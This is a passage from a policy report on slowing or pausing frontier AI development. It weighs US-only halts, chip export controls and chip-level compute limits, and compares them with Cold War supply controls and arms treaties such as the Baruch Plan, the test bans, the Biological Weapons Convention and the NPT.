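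Amodei has asked for a narrower law. In the November essay, as Lifland quotes it, he wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over when to use it, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. The government would have to justify each refusal separately, whereas a compute threshold would apply to every company at once.

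### How much time would a US-only halt gain?

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American halt. Parekh wrote in November 2026 that the US lead was growing to nine months, from between three and six, as Washington and American companies moved against smuggling, remote access and distillation. Parekh, a commentator, published this figure ten days after the new rule took effect, so it is closer to a forecast than a measurement. Gan's model allows 12 months for a rival that starts six months behind.

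These figures show how long the United States could stop before losing its lead. The delay to superintelligence could be longer, because China might advance more slowly once it had nobody to follow. If the United States stayed halted, the delay would be

D = L + M × (1/s − 1)

- D is the delay in months.
- L is the time China needs to catch up.
- M is the time American developers would have needed to get from the stopping point to superintelligence.
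- s is China's speed at the frontier as a fraction of the American speed.

The table assumes that M is 24 months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| China's speed at the frontier | Delay if China catches up in 6 months | Delay if China catches up in 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the American speed | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half | 30 months | 33 months |
| A quarter | 78 months | 81 months |

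China's speed matters much more here than the size of the American lead. That is an argument for combining a halt with chip controls. But in every row China would build superintelligence first, and few American governments would accept that. If the United States resumed as soon as China caught up, the delay would be only six or nine months, however fast China moved.

Even supporters of a modest slowdown want more than that. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work. Lifland wants many years.

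Milder domestic measures would gain even less time. Lifland's team modelled a rule that a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model in its AI research. Even if the rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027, AI that matches the best human researchers would arrive about two months later, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to five months later. The team estimates that Anthropic's decision to put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks gains only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland considers all these figures very uncertain.

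### What would it cost?

The November 2026 rule on remote access gives an idea of the commercial cost. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Banks put loans for related projects on hold. Nanos and colleagues value the affected trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

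A halt at home would cost much more, because American companies buy most of the world's AI chips. They could still sell access to existing models, but would have much less reason to buy new chips or build data centres for research. Investors who had paid for future models would also lose money.

Allies would have reason to resist. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would have to restrict major exporters to enforce an American decision. Chatham House warns that Washington's unpredictability is already making friendly countries wary of depending on AI systems they do not control, and that some are building their own. More national AI projects would make a later pause harder to enforce.

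China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 the United States suspended its rule extending the entity list to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China paused new limits on rare-earth exports, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). China had therefore used its export limits to get a US control suspended. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. American companies could build new refineries, but that would take years, probably longer than the lead a US-only halt would use up.

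The most serious risk is a conflict over Taiwan. China has some reason to avoid a war there while its companies depend on Taiwanese chips, but cutting off the supply completely would remove that reason. A blockade of the island would stop most of the world's AI chip production. China's claim to Taiwan has little to do with AI, and a war would do China enormous harm, so chip controls alone are unlikely to cause one. But if Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain lasting dominance through AI, Taiwan's factories would be an obvious target.

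### Limits built into the chips

Export controls lose most of their force once a chip reaches its buyer. Chips could instead carry limits that continue to work after the sale. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines such limits with chip tracking, export controls and production quotas. Four of its mechanisms would be in the hardware:

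- A cap on operations would stop a chip or cluster from exceeding a set amount of computation.
- An offline licence would be a coded key that lets a chip work for a limited time or number of operations. The owner would then need a new key, but the chip would not need an internet connection.
- A fixed set would restrict fast connections to a small group of chips, which makes it hard to combine many groups for one large training run.
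- Model locking would restrict which models a chip can run.

Licences that cap a chip's operations would have to be combined with limits on connections between chips. An H100 running at 40% of capacity performs about 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so a licence for that amount would let the owner run a chatbot for a month. But 1,000 chips with the same licence could together complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Limiting connections would make it harder to pool licences in this way.

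Licences that expire would also help regulators respond to algorithmic progress, since each new licence could allow less computation than the last. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests of capability to set the limit, and lowering it if a new model matches an older one with less computation.

Very little of this is in use. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that can estimate where a customer's chips are. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory, but it is not yet law. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware mechanisms in particular are not all ready to deploy. Ansari estimates that metering on the chip is years from wide use. The millions of AI chips already in use would not have it, and neither would Huawei's chips.

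The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends speeding up development through a government-industry consortium, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's consent.

The first objection is security. A mechanism that can disable a chip is a target for hackers, and a stolen key or a software fault could shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. A state that owned the chips could also take them apart and try to remove the limits.

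Foreign buyers would also have to trust whoever held the keys. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches and that adding them would help hackers. If Washington alone could renew licences, every foreign customer would depend on American politics from month to month, and some would choose Huawei's weaker chips. Each lost customer would reduce the share of the world's computing power that the limits covered. Buyers would accept the keys more easily if several governments held them jointly, but joint control would require the kind of agreement a unilateral pause is meant to avoid.

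### Chip controls as leverage

Chip controls may be more useful for obtaining an agreement than for replacing one. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, so that Beijing prefers a mutual deal.

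Critics reply that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China but that the two countries do not trust each other. Washington did not adopt the chip controls to obtain a pause, and China has little reason to think it would lift them in return for one.

Both effects could be real, and they would work against each other. Suppose a deal is worth 6 to China if the United States keeps it and nothing if the United States cheats, while a race is worth 4. China should accept only if it thinks the chance that the United States will keep the deal is above 4/6, or 67%. If controls cut the value of racing to 2, the required chance falls to 33%. But if the same controls convinced China that the chance was only 30%, it would refuse a deal it might have accepted before. The controls help only if they lower the chance China requires by more than they lower its estimate of that chance.

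The reaction to Amodei's first pacing essay suggests the loss of trust is a serious problem. Amodei proposed eventual coordination with China but also asked Washington to stop selling it powerful chips and chip-making equipment. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These remarks appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders would accept in private. But Xiang's objection is fair, because asking a country to slow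 down while its rival's lead grows amounts to asking it to accept defeat.

Washington has also weakened its position by selling exemptions from its chip controls. Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* that President Trump first asked for 20% of the revenue from certain AI chips sold to China and settled for 15% after talks with Nvidia's chief executive. If China can get chips through such deals, it has little reason to offer a pause in return for them.

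The main proposals differ most on whether American companies should stop before China agrees to anything.

| Proposal | American developers | Purpose of chip controls | If China refuses a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down but keep training | Protect the US lead while companies work on safety | Keep the controls and continue at a measured pace |
| AI Futures Project | Pause at once, then negotiate | Slow China if talks fail | Follow "Plan B" |
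| Chatham House | No halt proposed | Serve as one of several layers that allies run together | Not addressed |

Amodei supports both talks and firm controls because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping China catch up. As Rhodium Group describes this camp's reasoning, if AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if something also slows China. Amodei has since said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubts it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*.

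The AI Futures Project reverses the order. Lifland urges a halt before any talks, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Plan B applies only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China down to gain more time. An American pause would address Xiang's objection better than anything in Amodei's plan, because the United States would be giving up part of its own lead.

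Chatham House focuses on making controls work, not on a pause. It recommends supplementing chip controls with compute thresholds, limits on who can run advanced models and at what scale, and identity checks on people who use them through cloud services. A rival would find this combination harder to evade than chip controls alone. But if each country applied the measures separately, evaders would use the gaps between national systems, so Chatham House wants allies to build them together. A joint system would be stronger than American controls alone, but it would also give allies a say in when to lift the controls, which could complicate a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

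Lifland's order carries a risk that Amodei's avoids. A US lead of six to nine months would leave little time for talks during a pause, whereas the US–Soviet negotiations on START I took nine years. The US government would have to judge within months whether China was negotiating in earnest or using the time to catch up.

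## What happened when states controlled other technologies through their supply?

The United States has tried several times to control a dangerous technology by restricting the materials, tools or parts it needs. Four Cold War cases cover the main variants, with controls on a raw material (uranium ore), a finished product (reactor fuel), a machine (the gas centrifuge) and a wide range of industrial goods (the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc).

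### Uranium ore

Every nuclear bomb starts with uranium, which a state must either enrich or turn into plutonium in a reactor. Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco* recounts that American geologists in the 1940s believed workable deposits were rare enough to justify trying to control them all. In 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, led the effort, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

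The chokepoint was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which had exceptionally rich ore. The Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of ore from the Congo in 1944, and Groves had paid $37.5 million into the Trust by 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

Groves reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (December 1945) that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of output from existing producers. But they had only 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that a country could develop over ten years or more if it ignored the cost. The rest of those deposits were in Russia and Argentina. Groves thought Russia could probably not exploit its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

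Stalin's government mined low-grade uranium ore in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, partly with forced labour. In 1945, Soviet teams also found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, roughly what General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, considered the minimum working stock for an atomic project. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, said this find saved about a year. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A year earlier, Groves had told the *Saturday Evening Post* that the country lacked the industry and the scientists to come close to building one.

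The shortage of ore probably slowed the first Soviet reactors, but ore was only one of several obstacles, and Soviet spies had supplied the bomb's design. The buying campaign also encouraged prospecting. By 1953 the United States was getting uranium from South Africa, Portugal and its own mines, though the Congo still supplied the most, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre of the Cold War*.

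American secrecy had another drawback. A 1946 law stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain and Canada, which had worked on the Manhattan Project. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) argues that Washington underestimated how determined Britain would be to build its own bomb. Britain tested one in 1952.

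### Reactor fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5%, and bombs usually use about 90%. Raising the share is called enrichment, and before the centrifuge it took enormous plants. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes a description of an early plant that used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Western bloc countries that wanted enriched fuel therefore bought it from the United States.

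The United States used this position to get inspections. After the Soviet and British tests, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power, and in 1954 Congress allowed American companies to provide it if the recipients accepted safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. Gallagher and colleagues cite a 1955 National Security Council directive, which reasoned that helping to build foreign reactors would let the United States learn what other countries were doing and gain influence over it.

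The NPT later required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on its entire nuclear programme. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) finds that offers of nuclear technology were effective in persuading states to join. This is the most successful of the four cases, and it worked by supplying the technology with conditions attached.

American dominance of uranium enrichment ended in the 1970s as European plants opened. A common explanation is that the United States had made itself an unreliable supplier. It had briefly stopped taking new orders because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dates the halt to 1973 in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), but the usual date in other histories is 1974.

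Whichever date is used, the closure came too late to explain why Europe began developing enrichment. West Germany and the Netherlands were working on centrifuges by the late 1950s, and Britain and France by 1960. Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, dates from 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. France set up its own consortium, Eurodif, in 1973. By about 1970 the centrifuge had become the cheapest enrichment method, which would have attracted competitors even if American supply had been reliable. The closure probably strengthened the case for building more plants and helped those plants find customers.

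A more general wish to avoid depending on the United States explains much more. According to Kemp, self-sufficiency was the stated aim of the European programmes from the start. The United States could have delayed its competitors by being a more reliable supplier, but it probably could not have kept them out.

The safeguards outlasted the monopoly because they had become treaty obligations. But European enrichment created a new source of leaks. In 1975 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich the uranium for its first bomb.

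### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, leaving the gas in the middle richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through many in turn.

The United States tried early to keep gas centrifuge technology from spreading. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how the occupation authorities in West Germany blocked a sale of centrifuges to Brazil in 1954. But the important design came from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists had helped develop a simple and effective machine. One of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt it in the United States between 1958 and 1960, and the US government published his reports. Washington then persuaded Western governments to classify centrifuge research, but the basic information was already circulating. Countries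 including China, Australia, Sweden, India, Japan and Brazil went on to start their own programmes.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the basic centrifuge is now within reach of nearly all states, without foreign help or controlled materials. The build times come from the chapter in Sokolski's volume:

- Of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 started with small, simple machines, and 14 developed them without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons.
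- Programmes working alone took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a machine ready for mass production.
- Early American and British teams of no more than 15 people each needed about 15 months.
- Australia took almost six years, the slowest on record, but its team never exceeded six people.

A plant with about 5,000 basic machines could make enough material for roughly one bomb a year. A West German model cost about $1,800 in 1959, in 2012 dollars, so 5,000 machines at that price would cost about $9 million.

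Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's view that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp attributes this to ordinary industry improving while the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same.

All 20 countries in the sample eventually obtained centrifuges, so it provides little evidence about countries that tried and failed or never started. Many of the 20 were also rich industrial states. The 25 months cover only the time to a working design, after which a country would still have to build a factory, a plant and a weapon.

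Critics argue that the countries that caused the most concern depended on foreign help. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, holds that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign purchases. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, finds that few states seeking nuclear weapons have succeeded without outside help. Iraq's programme began in 1987 and floundered until German engineers helped, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

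Iran began work on centrifuges around 1985 and first got a group of them running on uranium in 2006. That took about 21 years, ten times Kemp's average. Export controls explain some of the difference, but so do a war with Iraq, a diplomatic suspension of the work and the centrifuge's design. Kemp argues that the model Khan sold was much harder to build than the simple Soviet one, so buying on the black market may have slowed Iran and Pakistan.

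In the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive*, a panel of former officials and inspectors studied Iranian documents that Israel had seized. It concluded that export controls slowed Iran's programme and raised its cost but could not have stopped it. Controls also gave warning, because a state that tries to buy restricted parts risks exposure. In one of Kemp's cases, the Soviet Union did not need to buy anything abroad for its first large centrifuge plant, so the United States learned of the plant only 34 years after it opened.

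Kemp would keep the controls, which still make advanced centrifuges harder to get, but thinks governments should do more to address why states want the bomb. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp pointed out that most countries with centrifuges have never built weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, credits the NPT for this, whose members benefit from their neighbours' restraint.

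### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950. Its members, which included most NATO countries and Japan, kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods that they would not sell to communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Any member could veto additions to the lists, and each member enforced the lists within its own country.

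Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, examines how such different countries cooperated. In the early years, they did so because the Korean War made them fear a general war and because the United States could threaten to withhold aid. After the 1953 armistice, the allies wanted to trade again, and CoCom shortened its lists three times in five years. The United States kept longer lists of its own, so its companies lost sales to European competitors.

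Computers often caused disputes. In 1970 Britain asked to sell fast computers with American parts to a Soviet physics institute. The Pentagon objected, but President Nixon approved the sale with safeguards against military use. American companies also asked for exceptions, and those they received in the first half of 1970 covered $18.6 million of computers, up from $1.5 million in all of 1969.

The rules tightened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1982 the Reagan administration went further and imposed sanctions on European companies for helping to build a gas pipeline from Siberia, although their own governments supported it. The allies protested, and the administration lifted them within months.

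The best-known violation became public in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment, which a shipyard could use to make quieter submarine propellers. American politicians claimed the sale had done $30 billion in damage. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) calls the reasoning hyperbolic because it assumed the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. The Soviet navy had also learned from spies how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, so it had other reasons and means to make them quieter. Still, the case showed that two companies could undo a control that some fifteen governments had agreed on.

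Western analysts in the 1980s commonly put Soviet computing about a decade behind the West, but the CoCom embargo was only one cause. Soviet planners had decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, which tied them to ageing designs, and their factories struggled to make reliable chips. According to *The Foreign Service Journal*, researchers have seldom tested the effects of export controls rigorously.

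The controls probably affected the Soviet military less than the civilian economy. In 1982 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could make enough basic integrated circuits for its armed forces, but not for its whole economy. A study of missile guidance cited by Gallagher and colleagues found that Soviet engineers had chosen designs that needed less computing power, and that Western analysts had exaggerated how much the controls held them back.

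The cost to the United States is also uncertain. Gallagher and colleagues link tight controls to a fall in American exports from 8.2% of GDP in 1980 to 5.2% in 1986. The dollar rose steeply for much of that period, which probably explains more of the fall.

Despite the quarrels, the allies kept the system going for more than four decades. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* contrasts that record with today's weakening alliances. The two blocs traded little anyway, which helped, as Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes. China today, however, trades with nearly all the countries whose cooperation Washington needs.

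### Delay and what it bought

| What suppliers controlled | Who controlled it | How long it worked | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | United States and Britain | About five years | Soviet mining at any cost, captured stocks and new discoveries |
| Reactor fuel | United States | About 20 years | European and Soviet competitors |
| Centrifuges | United States and allies, later a wider group of suppliers | From 1960, but weakly against simple machines by the 1980s | Published designs and better ordinary industry |
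| Military and industrial technology | CoCom members | 1950–1994, with changing lists | The end of the Cold War |

Gallagher and colleagues reviewed controls during and after the Cold War and concluded that denying technology to determined states slowed them but rarely stopped them, and often led them to develop their own. Arrangements that shared technology under agreed rules were formally weaker but lasted longer.

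This record may understate what controls can do, since it omits any governments that never started a weapons programme because the parts were too hard to get. The fuel case also suggests that delay is worth more when somebody uses the extra time. American fuel gave other countries a reason to accept inspections while they had few other sources, and the NPT then kept those inspections in place. Trade limits can also support an existing treaty, as they did in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals.

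Supply control also needs the main rivals to restrict supply together. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on whether powerful states stop suppliers from competing for buyers, as the United States and the Soviet Union both did. If the United States blocked AI chip sales to other countries during a pause, Huawei could supply those countries once it had chips to spare. Chinese cooperation would therefore matter even for controls aimed at third countries.

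### Are AI chips easier to control?

AI chips are far harder to copy than centrifuges. Fifteen people developed a usable centrifuge in 15 months, whereas EUV lithography machines took decades to develop and only ASML makes them. Chips look like a good target for supply controls by the tests that Gallagher and colleagues propose, because they are physical, a few suppliers make the critical parts, and the factories need rare skills.

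Two of the other tests point the opposite way, because controls work less well on goods with a large civilian market and on technology that has already spread. Hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs a uranium centrifuge, but companies in almost every country want AI chips, and suppliers ship millions of H100-equivalents a year. China already has far more chips than one frontier training run needs. As with Soviet circuits, a shortage that hurts the whole economy may still leave plenty for a project the government prioritizes.

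How well a control works also depends on its purpose. A country racing the United States must match chips that improve every year, while one breaking a pause needs only enough computing power to pass a fixed limit. Kemp attributed the failure of centrifuge controls to a similar problem, in which the technology required stayed the same while other countries' industry improved. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on a five-nanometre-class process, roughly the level SMIC has reached. Better algorithms would further reduce the computing power needed.

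The centrifuge also made the old chokepoint irrelevant. Nobody had to copy an American plant that used more power than Detroit, because centrifuges needed only a small fraction of the electricity. In AI, a new training method or type of chip could similarly reduce the need for EUV machines before anyone else learned to build them.

Chips are in one way easier to control than centrifuges, because chips wear out within years, while a country that knows how to build centrifuges can keep replacing them. But a trained model does not wear out and its owner can copy it, whereas each new bomb needs more enriched uranium.

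The fuel case suggests supplying chips to countries that accept inspections, but chips are easier to misuse than reactor fuel. The United States could sell the fuel at fairly low risk because it could not be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The chips that run a chatbot can also train a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to check their use continually.

The United States may also have less time to bargain with chips than it had with nuclear technology. Fourteen years passed between the 1954 law that allowed nuclear exports under safeguards and the signing of the NPT in 1968. If Chinese chip production grows as fast as the more optimistic forecasts suggest, US chips may keep their current bargaining value for only about four years.

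## Why did some arms and environmental treaties hold while others failed?

Unlike supply controls, which can constrain states without their agreement, treaties depend on states restraining themselves. Their record is mixed, and four factors help to explain it: what members gave up, whether others could detect cheating, what a state could gain by cheating, and which states did not join.

### The Baruch Plan

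In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, told the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

The offer grew out of a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other experts had written for the State Department. They assumed that inspections alone would not stop cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread these plants across several countries, so that no state would have a big advantage if the system collapsed.

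Baruch made the plan tougher. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the main changes:

- No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.
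- Private companies would keep mining and refining uranium.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Baruch fought hardest over the Security Council veto, although it mattered little, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, up to going to war, whatever the Council decided. Some American officials said so at the time, but Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that it was hard to back down.

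The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only leverage was that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Washington wanted to learn both before deciding whether to go ahead with the deal. The order Gromyko proposed was just as one-sided, since the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Whatever the order, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

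In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended the plan. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had slowed its bomb programme during the talks. Together they had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

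Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was set on having a bomb, many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They also draw a more hopeful lesson, that governments may adopt radical proposals as official policy when a technology is frightening enough. They caution that this is a single case and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

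The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The later history of nuclear weapons partly supports this. Partial measures slowed their spread to new countries, but for decades they did not stop the two leading powers from building more, and an AI pause would have to stop the leaders first.

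### Nuclear tests

The first halt to nuclear testing began without a treaty in late 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped testing while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. No inspectors monitored the halt, and the three countries had not agreed to give notice before resuming tests. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though it did not do so then. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

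On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of nuclear tests, which it must have prepared during the talks. Two months later it set off the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test but needed until April 1962 to restart a full programme in the atmosphere. By planning the end of the moratorium in advance, the Soviet Union gained several months on the United States. An AI company could likewise design its next training run during a pause and start it on the day the pause collapsed.

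The next attempt succeeded because it covered fewer kinds of tests. Tests in the air scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect. Underground tests can look like small earthquakes, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union offered only two or three. In July 1963 the negotiators stopped trying to ban underground tests and agreed within two weeks to ban the rest.

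The 1963 treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere but hardly slowed the arms race. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes that all the nuclear powers went on testing underground to develop new weapons. Well over half of all nuclear tests took place after 1963. France and China never joined, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. An AI treaty that banned only what satellites can see would have a similar gap, because developers could move their work to smaller sites.

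The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never taken effect. It lacks ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

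Governments have mostly kept to the nuclear test ban treaty anyway. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past 30 years. The last confirmed one was North Korea's in 2017, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing*. One reason is that the older nuclear powers gave up little, since they already had data from hundreds of tests and could simulate much of the rest on computers. Another is that a worldwide network of sensors, set up for the treaty, picks up all but very small explosions, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

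That restraint on nuclear testing is now under strain. Kimball (2025) reports that in October 2025 President Trump suggested the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis". Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In August 2026 a State Department official argued that suspected Chinese tests justify American preparations for testing, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026). In September the Russian foreign ministry said that an order by Trump to start preparing for tests was a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. AFSA notes that Russia said in 2023 it would not test unless the United States did so first.

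The dispute is about explosions near the limit of what sensors can detect. A state can muffle a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. At the end of September, the US government set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn to recognise such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). A few days later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the American and Chinese governments were discussing visits to each other's sites. Visits could settle more than sensors alone, and would set a rare precedent for Chinese and American inspectors working on each other's territory.

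Other countries don't automatically accept American intelligence. Before the 2026 NPT review conference, VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, expected the large group of non-aligned states not to criticise China on the basis of US claims. If the US accused China of a secret AI training run, it could expect the same reaction unless it was willing to publish evidence.

### Biological weapons

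The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought germ weapons had little military use, so a state that cheated would gain little.

The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, but around the time it signed, it began to expand its weapons programme under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Western governments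 learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Cheating was easy to hide because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons, and a small sample of bacteria can be grown to replace a destroyed stockpile. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to show that it wasn't.

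In 1995 negotiators began working on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Scher's proposals for verifying limits on AI research face both objections, since a small group can do much of that research on a few chips and a thorough inspector would see a company's best methods.

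The Biological Weapons Convention has some value, since nearly every country has joined and no government openly claims a right to germ weapons. But it relied on members having little desire for these weapons, and the Soviet Union wanted them.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. North Korea is the only country that has joined the treaty, left it and then tested a bomb.

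Comparing Kennedy's forecast with the outcome exaggerates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to choose alarming numbers. Some countries also lost interest in nuclear weapons for reasons other than the treaty. Sweden, for instance, wound down its weapons work in the 1960s, when its military decided that a bomb was not worth the cost.

American protection is part of the reason more countries haven't built nuclear weapons. The US nuclear guarantee covers about 30 allies without nuclear weapons of their own, including several that could build a bomb quickly, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. The US also used its protection as leverage in the 1970s, when it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret nuclear weapons work by warning that they could lose its support.

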